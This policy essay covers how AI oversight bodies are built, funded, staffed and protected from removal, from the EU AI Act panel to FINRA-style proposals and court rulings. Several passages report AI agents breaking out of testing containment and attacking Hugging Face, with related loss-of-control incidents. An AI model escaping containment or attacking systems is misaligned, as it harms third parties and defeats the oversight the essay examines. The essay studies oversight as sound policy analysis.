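### Does an alert oblige the Commission to act?

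An alert obliges the AI Office to evaluate the warning and make a decision, but it does not oblige the Commission to act on the model. After an alert, the Commission "may exercise" its powers under Article 90. Under Article 92 it "may" evaluate a model, "in particular" after an alert, and can request access to the model and its source code to do so. Under Article 52 it "may designate" a model as presenting systemic risks, on its own initiative or after an alert.

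The strongest powers are in Article 93, under which the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The panel has no vote on these measures. Its members' most direct role is to advise on them and, if the Commission appoints them, to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

The Commission can use all these powers without an alert, but an alert adds a deadline and a dated document. If a model later did serious harm, the document would show that at least 31 of the Commission's own experts had warned about it. An official deciding whether to close an alert would presumably consider that, though the pressure is weaker if the public is unlikely to find out about the warning.

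On the five-degree scale, the panel's alert ranks at the first degree, being heard, although the panel is more assured of a hearing than most advisers. Its request for information comes closer to the second, the duty to answer, but the reasons for a refusal go to the panel, whereas with Britain's carbon budgets they go to the public. The Commission accurately describes the panel as an "expert advisory body".

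The AI Office could publish its reasons for closing an alert, leaving out confidential business information, as the secretariat already has to do with the panel's opinions and recommendations. An alert might describe a weakness that attackers could use or contain a developer's trade secrets, and the Commission would have to defend a recall in court. These concerns justify editing the explanation but not withholding it entirely. Publishing the reasons would raise the alert to the second degree without giving the panel any power over a model.

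### What the panel has done since June 2026

The European Commission invited applications between June and September 2025. It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), two months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information that same month. The law-firm account on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests covered safety, outside testing and monitoring, and others covered copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the safety questions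 had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

By then the Commission had a more urgent problem. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had reported similar incidents. On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). In her speech she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

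The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices in response. This is the panel's main known contribution to enforcement so far. Punto Informatico also credits the panel's advice for the questions about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. That seems doubtful, since the August requests covered the same subjects and went out weeks before the special meeting.

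Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies do report incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. The panel depends largely on the Commission for non-public information, so it probably did not know much more.

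A legal dispute could also limit what the panel can warn about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the panel could not send a valid alert about a model until its developer released it. On the Commission's reading, the panel would still have to wait until a model being tested had escaped.

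On 23 November, nearly six months after its members were appointed, the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and asked them to suggest topics. In the afternoon they were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

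Neither the Commission's report of that meeting nor the press accounts of the autumn's incidents mention a qualified alert, so the panel has probably not sent one. We can't be certain, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish, and the AI Office could close one without announcing it.

The lack of an alert is not necessarily a failure, because the attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge and the AI Office was already asking about it, so officials would have learned little from one. The power to issue alerts matters more when experts notice a danger in a model that nobody is investigating. It is too early to say whether this panel could do that, because its members have other jobs, little access to unpublished information and no pay for warnings that nobody requested. The AI Office has also appointed its own lead scientific adviser to support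 testing, according to Mätzler, and an adviser inside the office may find it easier to get officials' attention.

So far, the panel has had influence because the Commission has asked for its help. Virkkunen called the October meeting, and the questions went out under the AI Office's name and powers. Nothing in the Commission's account suggests that 20 members had to authorise a request. This informal route is quicker than the formal one, and the AI Office seems to have welcomed the help, but another commissioner could stop asking without breaking any rule.

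### The British institute and the UN panel

Britain's AI Security Institute has fewer legal rights than the EU panel but more practical experience of testing. The government set it up in 2023 inside what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an act of Parliament. Developers can legally refuse to show it their models. By contrast, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq.

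But the British institute's staff can test models before release through voluntary agreements, although they have no legal right to do so. The Commission says it will not apply the Act at that stage, so EU officials may see a model later despite their right to its source code. The British arrangement is easier to undo, though, because a developer can stop cooperating and ministers can close or redirect the institute without asking Parliament. The American testing centre also depends on agreements with developers.

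In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a broader mandate than the EU panel's and no enforcement role. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly, which includes almost every government in the world, appoints them. In the EU, the institution that the panel advises also appoints its members.

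The UN panel's job is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report, which the Assembly asked to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot demand information from developers or send a formal warning about a particular model. No government has to act on its reports, whereas the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about an EU alert.

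## Who should sit on the board, and who should pay for it?

Nobody on the EU's scientific panel may work for an AI developer, and the Commission pays for the work it requests. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing body that would instead get most of its money from developers and give them some of its seats.

### The Hassabis and Treasury plans

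In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a Standards Body under federal supervision. It would choose benchmarks, decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class" and exempt weaker models. Developers would give it their frontier models "up to 30 days before release". Its staff would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology and for signs of deception, and federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help on national security.

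Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government would require every frontier model to pass them before release in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body would move from the bottom of the scale of decision weight to close to the top, with a veto over releases. Hassabis does not say who, if anyone, could overrule it.

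Hassabis also sets no minimum length for the review, since "up to 30 days" is a maximum. A developer could hand over its model the evening before release and still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a stronger rule than the one Hassabis wrote.

The essay names two groups for the board: independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to run. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis added seats for industry and government. He said independent members would hold a majority, and he wanted some to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

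Three days after the essay appeared, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. The president had not yet seen the plan, and their sources could not say who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

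The Treasury plan would let Wall Street firms as well as AI companies help set the safety standards, which could affect the balance of the board. Banks fear AI-driven cyberattacks, so they have a reason to want strict tests for cyber risk, but they have no special reason to want them for biological risk.

### How FINRA fills its board

Both plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which the industry pays for and helps to run under the supervision of a government agency, the SEC. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them, and can fine them or expel them from the business.

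FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* by-law requires a board of 16 to 25 governors, with more public governors than industry ones. The board currently has 22 governors, of whom 11 are public, ten come from the industry and one is the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, three for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large firms. The board appoints the other industry governors and all the public ones from its nominating committee's list.

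Eleven is half of 22, so neither side can win alone under the by-law if everyone votes. The public governors need one more vote to carry a motion, and the industry governors need two more. Hassabis's majority of independents would be stricter, requiring 12 of the 22 seats.

Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but they still know the industry. They include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC's trading division. The chair, Scott Curtis of the brokerage Raymond James, is an industry governor, though the by-law gives the chair almost no power beyond presiding over meetings.

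Lawyers who represent investors against brokers have complained about this for years. *FINRA Governance Review*, from the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), argues that public governors who share the industry's outlook offer investors only a "veneer" of protection. The nominating committee needs only as many public members as industry members, so when the two sides are equal, one public member who leans towards the industry can decide who gets on the list of future public governors. InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) reported the association's charge that several of the 13 public governors at the time had ties to the industry. These lawyers earn their living from disputes with brokers, so they are hardly neutral, but readers can check the committee's makeup for themselves.

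The same problem would be worse for an AI board, because most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The board would have to decide whether a researcher who left one of these companies last year and still owns shares in it counts as independent.

### Who pays FINRA

Taxpayers do not fund FINRA. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts operating revenue for that year at $1,663 million. Regulatory fees on member firms, mostly charged on their income and trading volume, supplied 60%. Another 23% came from charges for services such as exams and registration, and 17% from contract work, including regulation that FINRA carries out for stock exchanges.

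Several rules limit FINRA's power to raise money. It must file every new fee with the SEC, which publishes the filing for public comment. Its budget assumes that it will collect no fines, so it doesn't need them to cover its costs. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and may spend the money only on four kinds of project, such as investor education, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. These rules help protect firms from a regulator that charges or fines them too much, but they do little to protect investors from one that is too lenient with firms.

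In 2025 FINRA's board gave member firms $150 million in rebates because heavy trading had brought in more fees than expected. FINRA is a non-profit that aims to break even, so this was not improper. But an AI testing body could always spend a surplus on more testing, and governors from AI companies would be voting on whether to give the money to their own companies instead.

The bigger difference is the number of payers. FINRA spreads its fees over some 3,200 firms, and a brokerage that stops paying cannot keep selling shares to the public. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers in the United States. If five of them split the cost equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving, and the body would no longer oversee its models. While participation is voluntary, a company can threaten to leave when it dislikes a result.

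### The argument over industry money

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, draws a comparison with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued debt also paid the agencies that rated it, and an issuer that expected a poor rating could go to a different agency. A single AI body would have no competitors, so developers could not do this once testing is compulsory. During the voluntary period, though, a developer can skip the test, which is easier than finding a more lenient agency.

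FINRA's enforcement record is the main evidence that industry funding makes a regulator lenient, and Kahn collects the complaints about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said that some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that bring securities lawsuits, but it worked from public records.

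The trend in cases is harder to interpret. FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Critics of industry funding would predict both this decline and the money FINRA hands back to its members. But InvestmentNews links the decline to the Trump administration's general retreat from regulation, which would have affected a government agency too. The number of actions has also been falling for about a decade, and better behaviour by brokers would reduce it.

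Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the EU panel, criticised the voluntary start. He told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a precise plan for moving to compulsory testing, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis would make testing compulsory only once the tests are effective and robust, so someone must judge whether they are. If the board does, company representatives will help decide when their own companies' obligations begin. Nguyen and colleagues believe there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so a company that wanted to delay could truthfully say for years that the tests were not robust yet. A date in the statute would remove that argument but might make weak tests compulsory.

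The defenders are also right that testing at this scale needs expensive computing and people whom the laboratories pay very well, and that a government office would struggle to afford either. CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall, who took over after the White House removed Collin Burns, resigned after about three months, and according to Kahn, the centre was believed to have lost influence in fights inside the administration. A body with its own income might be harder for officials to neglect or weaken.

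A private body that starts with volunteers may also be all that the Trump administration will accept, since it has said repeatedly that it does not want to license AI models. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for something closer to the agency that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models. The companies' praise is good evidence that the plan could pass but no evidence that it would work, since companies would also welcome a regulator they expected to be gentle.

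The arguments about talent and cost support taking the industry's money, but not giving the industry votes. Congress could charge developers a compulsory levy, fix it for several years and let them comment on the tests without a seat on the board. Seats could give the board knowledge that companies might otherwise keep to themselves, and might make companies more willing to accept bad results. Whether those benefits justify giving companies votes depends partly on how much a financial interest changes the way members vote.

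### Paying for three jobs separately

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three jobs, each with its own organisation and source of money, instead of relying on the make-up of the board. This is their answer to a worry among FINRA's critics about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest that move the whole board away from the public's priorities.

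- Standards. Somebody has to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should influence this.
- Infrastructure. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as the benchmarking group MLCommons could maintain, so that different testers' results are comparable.
- Evaluation. Institutions with a record of serving the public would test the models. The authors suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

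Under the proposal, each company would also commit money and access to its models together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This would help when a company threatens to leave.

Of the three jobs, setting the standards most needs protection from the companies, because it includes choosing the pass mark. Hassabis would have the body write its tests in consultation with the laboratories at first, then develop its own secret tests, partly so that developers could not train their models to pass. Under the three-way split, companies would have no part in choosing the pass mark, even in the early years.

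The split is less complete than it looks, because testing tools determine which dangers are easy to measure, and the companies that build the tools therefore keep some influence over what the testers find. The proposal does not specify where the neutral money for standards would come from. Congress is an obvious source, but relying on it would bring back the annual budget fights that industry funding was supposed to avoid. The three organisations could also blame one another. If a dangerous model passed, the testers could say they had applied the standard correctly, and the standard-setters could say nobody had told them the tools were missing something. The law would need to state which organisation is accountable for the result.

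### Reserving seats for the most advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, has given board seats to member states for their technical advancement since 1957. Each year, under Article VI of its statute, the outgoing Board of Governors chooses the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten.

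The General Conference, made up of all the member states, elects 22 more members for two-year terms. Regional quotas fix 20 of these seats: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for the remaining two regions. The last two seats go to states from particular groups of African and Asian regions. Each governor has one vote. Even if the ten most advanced states all came from one region, only 17 members would be chosen for their technology, so the elected members always have a majority.

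The formula secures a place for the states whose cooperation the agency most needs without letting them control it. But states have argued about it from the beginning. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through the agency's archives. At the drafting talks in 1956, Burma feared a "monopoly" by a few countries, and India warned of a new colonial situation. Egypt argued that any country given a seat for its superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority. The statute still contains no test of advancement, and the sitting board decides which states qualify. By 1969 the American delegation was describing the states with reserved places as "11 de facto permanent members", although the board formally chose them every year.

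African states had a different complaint. In 1956 the negotiators had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get one of three elected seats that belonged to no region. The region's candidate for that seat lost the first election, in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference approved two extra seats so that the region would have its share, but again failed to elect an African state. For a time the board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some governors called "second-class membership". The quotas now in the statute are more reliable because they do not depend on the majority keeping a promise.

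Seat formulas are also hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved a larger board, but two-thirds of member states must formally accept the amendment, and in 2026 it had still not come into force, even though the membership had kept growing. Whoever writes the seat formula for an AI board should expect it to last a long time, and it may become outdated sooner because AI companies rise and fall faster than nuclear powers.

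Hassabis's benchmarks would provide the proof Egypt wanted, because a developer would count as "frontier" only if its model reached a published score. But if the label also came with a board seat, the board would be choosing the scores that decide who joins it. Companies already on the board might prefer benchmarks that excluded a new rival, or ones that subjected it to the same expensive tests.

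### Do financial ties change votes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best place to look for an answer. It asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Many of these experts do paid work for drug companies, and the FDA has recorded their ties and their votes for years.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties to it. Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds of voting in its favour. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no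 ties, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance.

If a member with no ties would have a 60% chance of voting for the drug, odds 1.49 times as high would make that chance 69%, and odds five times as high would make it 88%. A nine-point increase in one member's chance of voting yes rarely changes a committee's result, but several members with the same tie could change it.

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that two earlier studies found no significant effect. Pham-Kanter attributes the difference to her much larger set of votes. Her results cannot show that the money caused the votes. Companies may invite people who already like the drug onto their advisory boards, and in that case ending the payments would not change their votes. This matters less for choosing members, since a board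 that wants an impartial vote should worry about an advocate whether the payment or the opinion came first.

The finding about competitors is the most useful one for AI. A rule that counted ties would treat an academic who advises four laboratories as more suspect than one who owns shares in a single laboratory. Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests the opposite. "Not all ties are alike," she told Relias Media, adding that a simple tally would lose some good along with the bad. She also detected no bias in members with ties only to competitors. That is mildly reassuring about letting companies judge one another's models, but the members she studied were outside experts, mostly with consulting fees or shares, and a full-time employee of a rival developer has more to gain from a delay.

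Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found more awkward results for the same kind of committee. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their financial conflicts did. After an act of Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, average expertise on the committees dropped sharply and members voted for approval more often, presumably the opposite of what Congress intended. Cooper and Golec conclude that excluding people with conflicts can also deprive a committee of knowledge.

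The board of five from the weighted-voting example, with one specialist and four lay members, illustrates this trade-off. Suppose the specialist's tie to the developer makes her lenient. She now judges 90% of safe models correctly but only 50% of dangerous ones, or 70% overall if the two are equally common. Even if all votes count equally, the board is still right more often with her than with a fifth lay member, so on this measure it should keep her.

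But the board passes about 35% of dangerous models with her and about 32% without her. If passing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, the board does better without her, even though it is wrong more often. So the case for excluding an expert depends on the direction of her bias as well as its size. If she briefed the other members but didn't vote, the board would keep some of her knowledge, though her leniency could also influence them.

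### Lay members and citizens chosen by lot

FDA committees also have members who are not there as scientists. The law requires a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and since 1991 the agency has added a patient representative. A legislature might hope that these members would balance experts with industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined the representatives' own ties in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*.

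They examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 and searched for the advocacy groups the consumer representatives were active in and for those groups' donors. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group had taken money from the company whose drug the committee was judging. At 89% of meetings of the committee for nervous-system drugs, a consumer representative had ties to a group of this kind.

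The committee often did not hear about these ties. The FDA's disclosure form focuses on the kinds of payment that scientists receive, with only a small catch-all section for everything else. The public cannot learn from the meeting itself who the groups' donors are. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected any votes, and a patient group may well favour a new drug for reasons unrelated to its donors. They counted only the donors they could find, so the true figures are probably higher.

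Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve seats on the AI body for public-interest organisations. They argue that the public won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The FDA's experience is a reason to make those organisations disclose their donors before they get a seat, and to ask about AI companies by name.

Choosing citizens by lot avoids the influence of whoever pays the advocates, because people drawn at random do not represent an organisation or depend on donors. Whoever briefs the citizens can still influence them, as some members of France's climate convention felt had happened. An AI panel could reduce this influence by letting citizens call their own witnesses, including critics of the testers.

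Citizens drawn by lot are better suited to questions that testing cannot answer, such as how many safe models they would hold back to keep one dangerous model off the market. They would add little to a vote on whether a filter works. A single lay governor can report only her own view on such trade-offs, but a random panel of 150, the size of the French convention, would usually come within about eight percentage points of what the whole country would say after the same briefing.

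That figure assumes that everyone drawn agrees to take part, but many people decline. Those who accept a long series of weekends on AI are likely to be more interested in it than their neighbours, and perhaps more worried or more enthusiastic. Organisers can balance a panel by age, region and education, but not easily by how much its members already cared about AI.

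## Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?

Rules that balance a board between experts, companies and citizens do little if one official can replace all its members at once. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced every member of a committee of vaccine experts. A year later the Supreme Court ruled that Congress generally cannot stop a president from dismissing the heads of agencies that enforce the law. Anyone designing an American AI body has to take both into account. Other countries have more freedom in choosing rules for appointment and removal.

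### Limits on the government that appoints

A law can require the minister to choose members from a list drawn up by an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences. The minister then cannot appoint an unqualified friend. But the academy gains a power that no voter gave it, and it will probably list people much like its existing members. Members of an AI board chosen this way would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

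A legislature can also insist on voting on each nominee. Nominees then have to answer questions in public before they hold any power, and the opposition gets a say whenever it controls the chamber. This slows appointments, and a hostile chamber may leave seats empty.

A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever can grant it, so some laws limit members to one term. The EU panel's terms last two years and are renewable, so its members have that incentive.

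A cooling-off period bars former members from working for the companies they oversaw, usually for a year or two. Alesina and Tabellini assumed in their model that officials work hard to impress future employers, and an AI tester's most likely future employer is a developer. But a ban makes the job harder to fill, since few researchers would give up a laboratory salary for several years and then stay out of their field for two more. The government could pay former members during the ban, which would cost little for a board of seven.

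Removal protection legally allows members to be dismissed only for stated causes, such as misconduct. The other tools depend on it. Staggered terms, for example, limit how many members one official can appoint only if that official can't dismiss the rest at will.

### What staggered terms do

If a board has seven members who serve seven-year terms, with one term ending each year, a government that lasts four years appoints four of them. It gains a majority only in its last year. A government's share of the seats is its time in office divided by the length of a term, so terms must last longer than eight years to keep a four-year government below half.

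The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, passes this test easily. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), the Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one seat opens every two years.

| Board of seven | Seats one four-year government fills | When it gets a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year terms, one ending each year | 4 | Fourth year |
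| 14-year terms, one ending every two years | 2 | Only if it stays for about eight years |
| Seven-year terms, all ending together | 7 or 0 | On the renewal date, if that falls in its term |
| Any terms, members removable at will | 7 | As soon as it likes |

Staggering the terms prevents a four-year government from filling the whole board by luck of timing, but the government still fills four seats on average. If all seven terms ended on the same day, it would have a 4 in 7 chance of filling every seat and a 3 in 7 chance of filling none, which also averages four.

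The table assumes that every member serves a full term. If each member had a 10% chance of leaving early in any year, about a third of those whose terms outlasted the government would leave before the government did. The government would then fill, on average, five of the seven seats under seven-year terms and nearly four under 14-year terms. AI specialists have many other job offers, so a board of them might well lose members faster than that.

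Long terms also have a drawback. A member who joined an AI board in 2020 for 14 years would have started before ChatGPT existed and would still be voting in 2034. Voters who elect a new government because they want a different approach to risk would have to wait years for their choice to affect the board. This delay is part of insulating a board from politics, and whether it is a fault depends on how technical the board's work is.

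The last row of the table overrides all the others, because a government that can dismiss members at will doesn't have to wait for any term to end.

### How a vaccine committee's advice gained legal force

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Formally, it only makes recommendations, which the CDC's director, or the health secretary above him, can reject or change. But Congress has passed several laws that tie money to those recommendations. KFF's *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States* describes these ties for each payer.

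- Since 2010 most private health plans have had to cover vaccines that ACIP recommends, free to the patient, once the CDC's director adopts the recommendation.
- The part of Medicare (the federal programme mainly for people over 65) that pays for prescription drugs has followed the same rule since 2022.
- Vaccines for Children, created in 1993, buys vaccines for children who are uninsured or qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It must use the list that ACIP itself draws up.

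The private-insurance rule is part of a wider preventive-care law that reaches more than 150 million people, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Preventive Services at Risk*. ACIP has more decision weight in the Vaccines for Children program, where its list determines what the government buys, than in private insurance, where an official can refuse its advice.

A minister who cannot overrule a committee may still be able to replace its members. Ministers gain more from choosing the members when the law gives the committee's votes more weight.

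### Seventeen dismissals and a lawsuit

On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. According to RISE Health's *Federal judge stops HHS, CDC vaccine policy overhaul*, he argued that public distrust and perceived conflicts of interest had undermined federal vaccine policy and that the changes would restore confidence. The worry about conflicts has some basis, since members of the FDA's drug committees with certain ties tended to vote more favorably. But dismissing a whole committee removes members whether or not they have such ties.

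He named the first replacements two days later. Appointments had historically taken about two years, with applications, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). In September, the new committee voted to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines as routine. In December, it voted eight to three to leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

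Kennedy's department also bypassed the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy did not consult ACIP before ordering the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 on the recommendation of three other officials.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, alleging that the exercise was a pretext for seating people who shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts ruled mostly for them. He found it likely that the January schedule and the remaking of the committee both broke the law (Murphy 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Congress requires federal advisory committees to be balanced, and in his view Kennedy had abandoned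 the screening that used to ensure it. He blocked 13 of the new members and suspended the committee's 2025 votes and the January schedule. The ruling is preliminary, so the court could still decide differently after a full hearing.

Retsef Levi, one of the blocked vaccine advisers, was puzzled that a judge thought himself able to assess their qualifications, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender. The outlet supports Kennedy, but Levi's objection is fair, and Estlund raised a similar problem about who can identify the wise. A judge is better able to assess whether the department advertised the posts, took applications and reviewed them, because that requires no knowledge of vaccines. If an AI statute specified those steps, a court could check whether they were followed.

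The government appealed only against the block on the 13 members. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained on the government's behalf that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on 6 October, Zorn argued that the committee could not meet because any new members would probably be challenged too. Some of the three appeal judges also had doubts about the order, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees.

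By early December the committee still could not meet. Murphy's order had removed most of the new members without bringing back the old ones, and the CDC was asking for fresh nominations.

The stalemate affects insurance coverage. In August the FDA approved Moderna's mFLUSIVA, a new type of flu vaccine, for people aged 50 and over. Medicare covers it because Congress wrote flu vaccine coverage into law, but private insurers don't have to, because ACIP has not voted on it. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* points out that this affects people between 50 and 64 most. They can still get an ordinary flu shot free.

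Insurers have partly stopped following the committee. In September 2025 their trade association said its members would keep covering the vaccines recommended at the start of that month, whatever the new ACIP decided. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told PBS News that this was "a huge vote of no confidence" (*How RFK Jr.'s hand-picked CDC advisory panel voted on COVID vaccines*). The association has since extended the promise to the end of 2027. The committee still has its legal weight, but it has lost much of its influence because insurers had followed it partly out of trust.

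Congress gave ACIP's recommendations legal weight but left much of the procedure for choosing its members to the health department. Kennedy could therefore drop that procedure without asking Congress, and nobody stopped him for nine months. An AI law that gives a body's findings legal force could also set out the procedure for appointing its members.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

The Supreme Court decided two cases about dismissal on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in both, but the decisions support different conclusions.

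The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had given it most of the usual protections, including Senate confirmation, staggered seven-year terms and a cap on members from one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the other remaining Democratic commissioner without alleging any of these, telling them their service was inconsistent with his priorities.

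In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause was unconstitutional. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same protection.

Roberts argued that officials who use executive power on the president's behalf must answer to him, since otherwise voters cannot judge him for what they do. The constitution gives that power to one president, and the founders preferred one to a council because the public would then know whom to hold responsible. James Madison described this accountability in 1789 as a chain running from the lowest officers up to the president, and from him to the community. Roberts denied that cutting the chain leads to a "promised land of technocratic governance" and thought it often just makes officials more obedient to Congress. He also saw nothing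 to stop Congress from taking most of the government away from the president if it could protect commissioners from removal whenever that seemed reasonable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in her dissent that the constitution has no provision on removal, that the founders disagreed about it more than Roberts acknowledged, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, suggested, as the dissenters did, that Congress might never have given these agencies such wide powers if it had known that the president would control them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that he also noted that Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back, because a president would probably veto the attempt.

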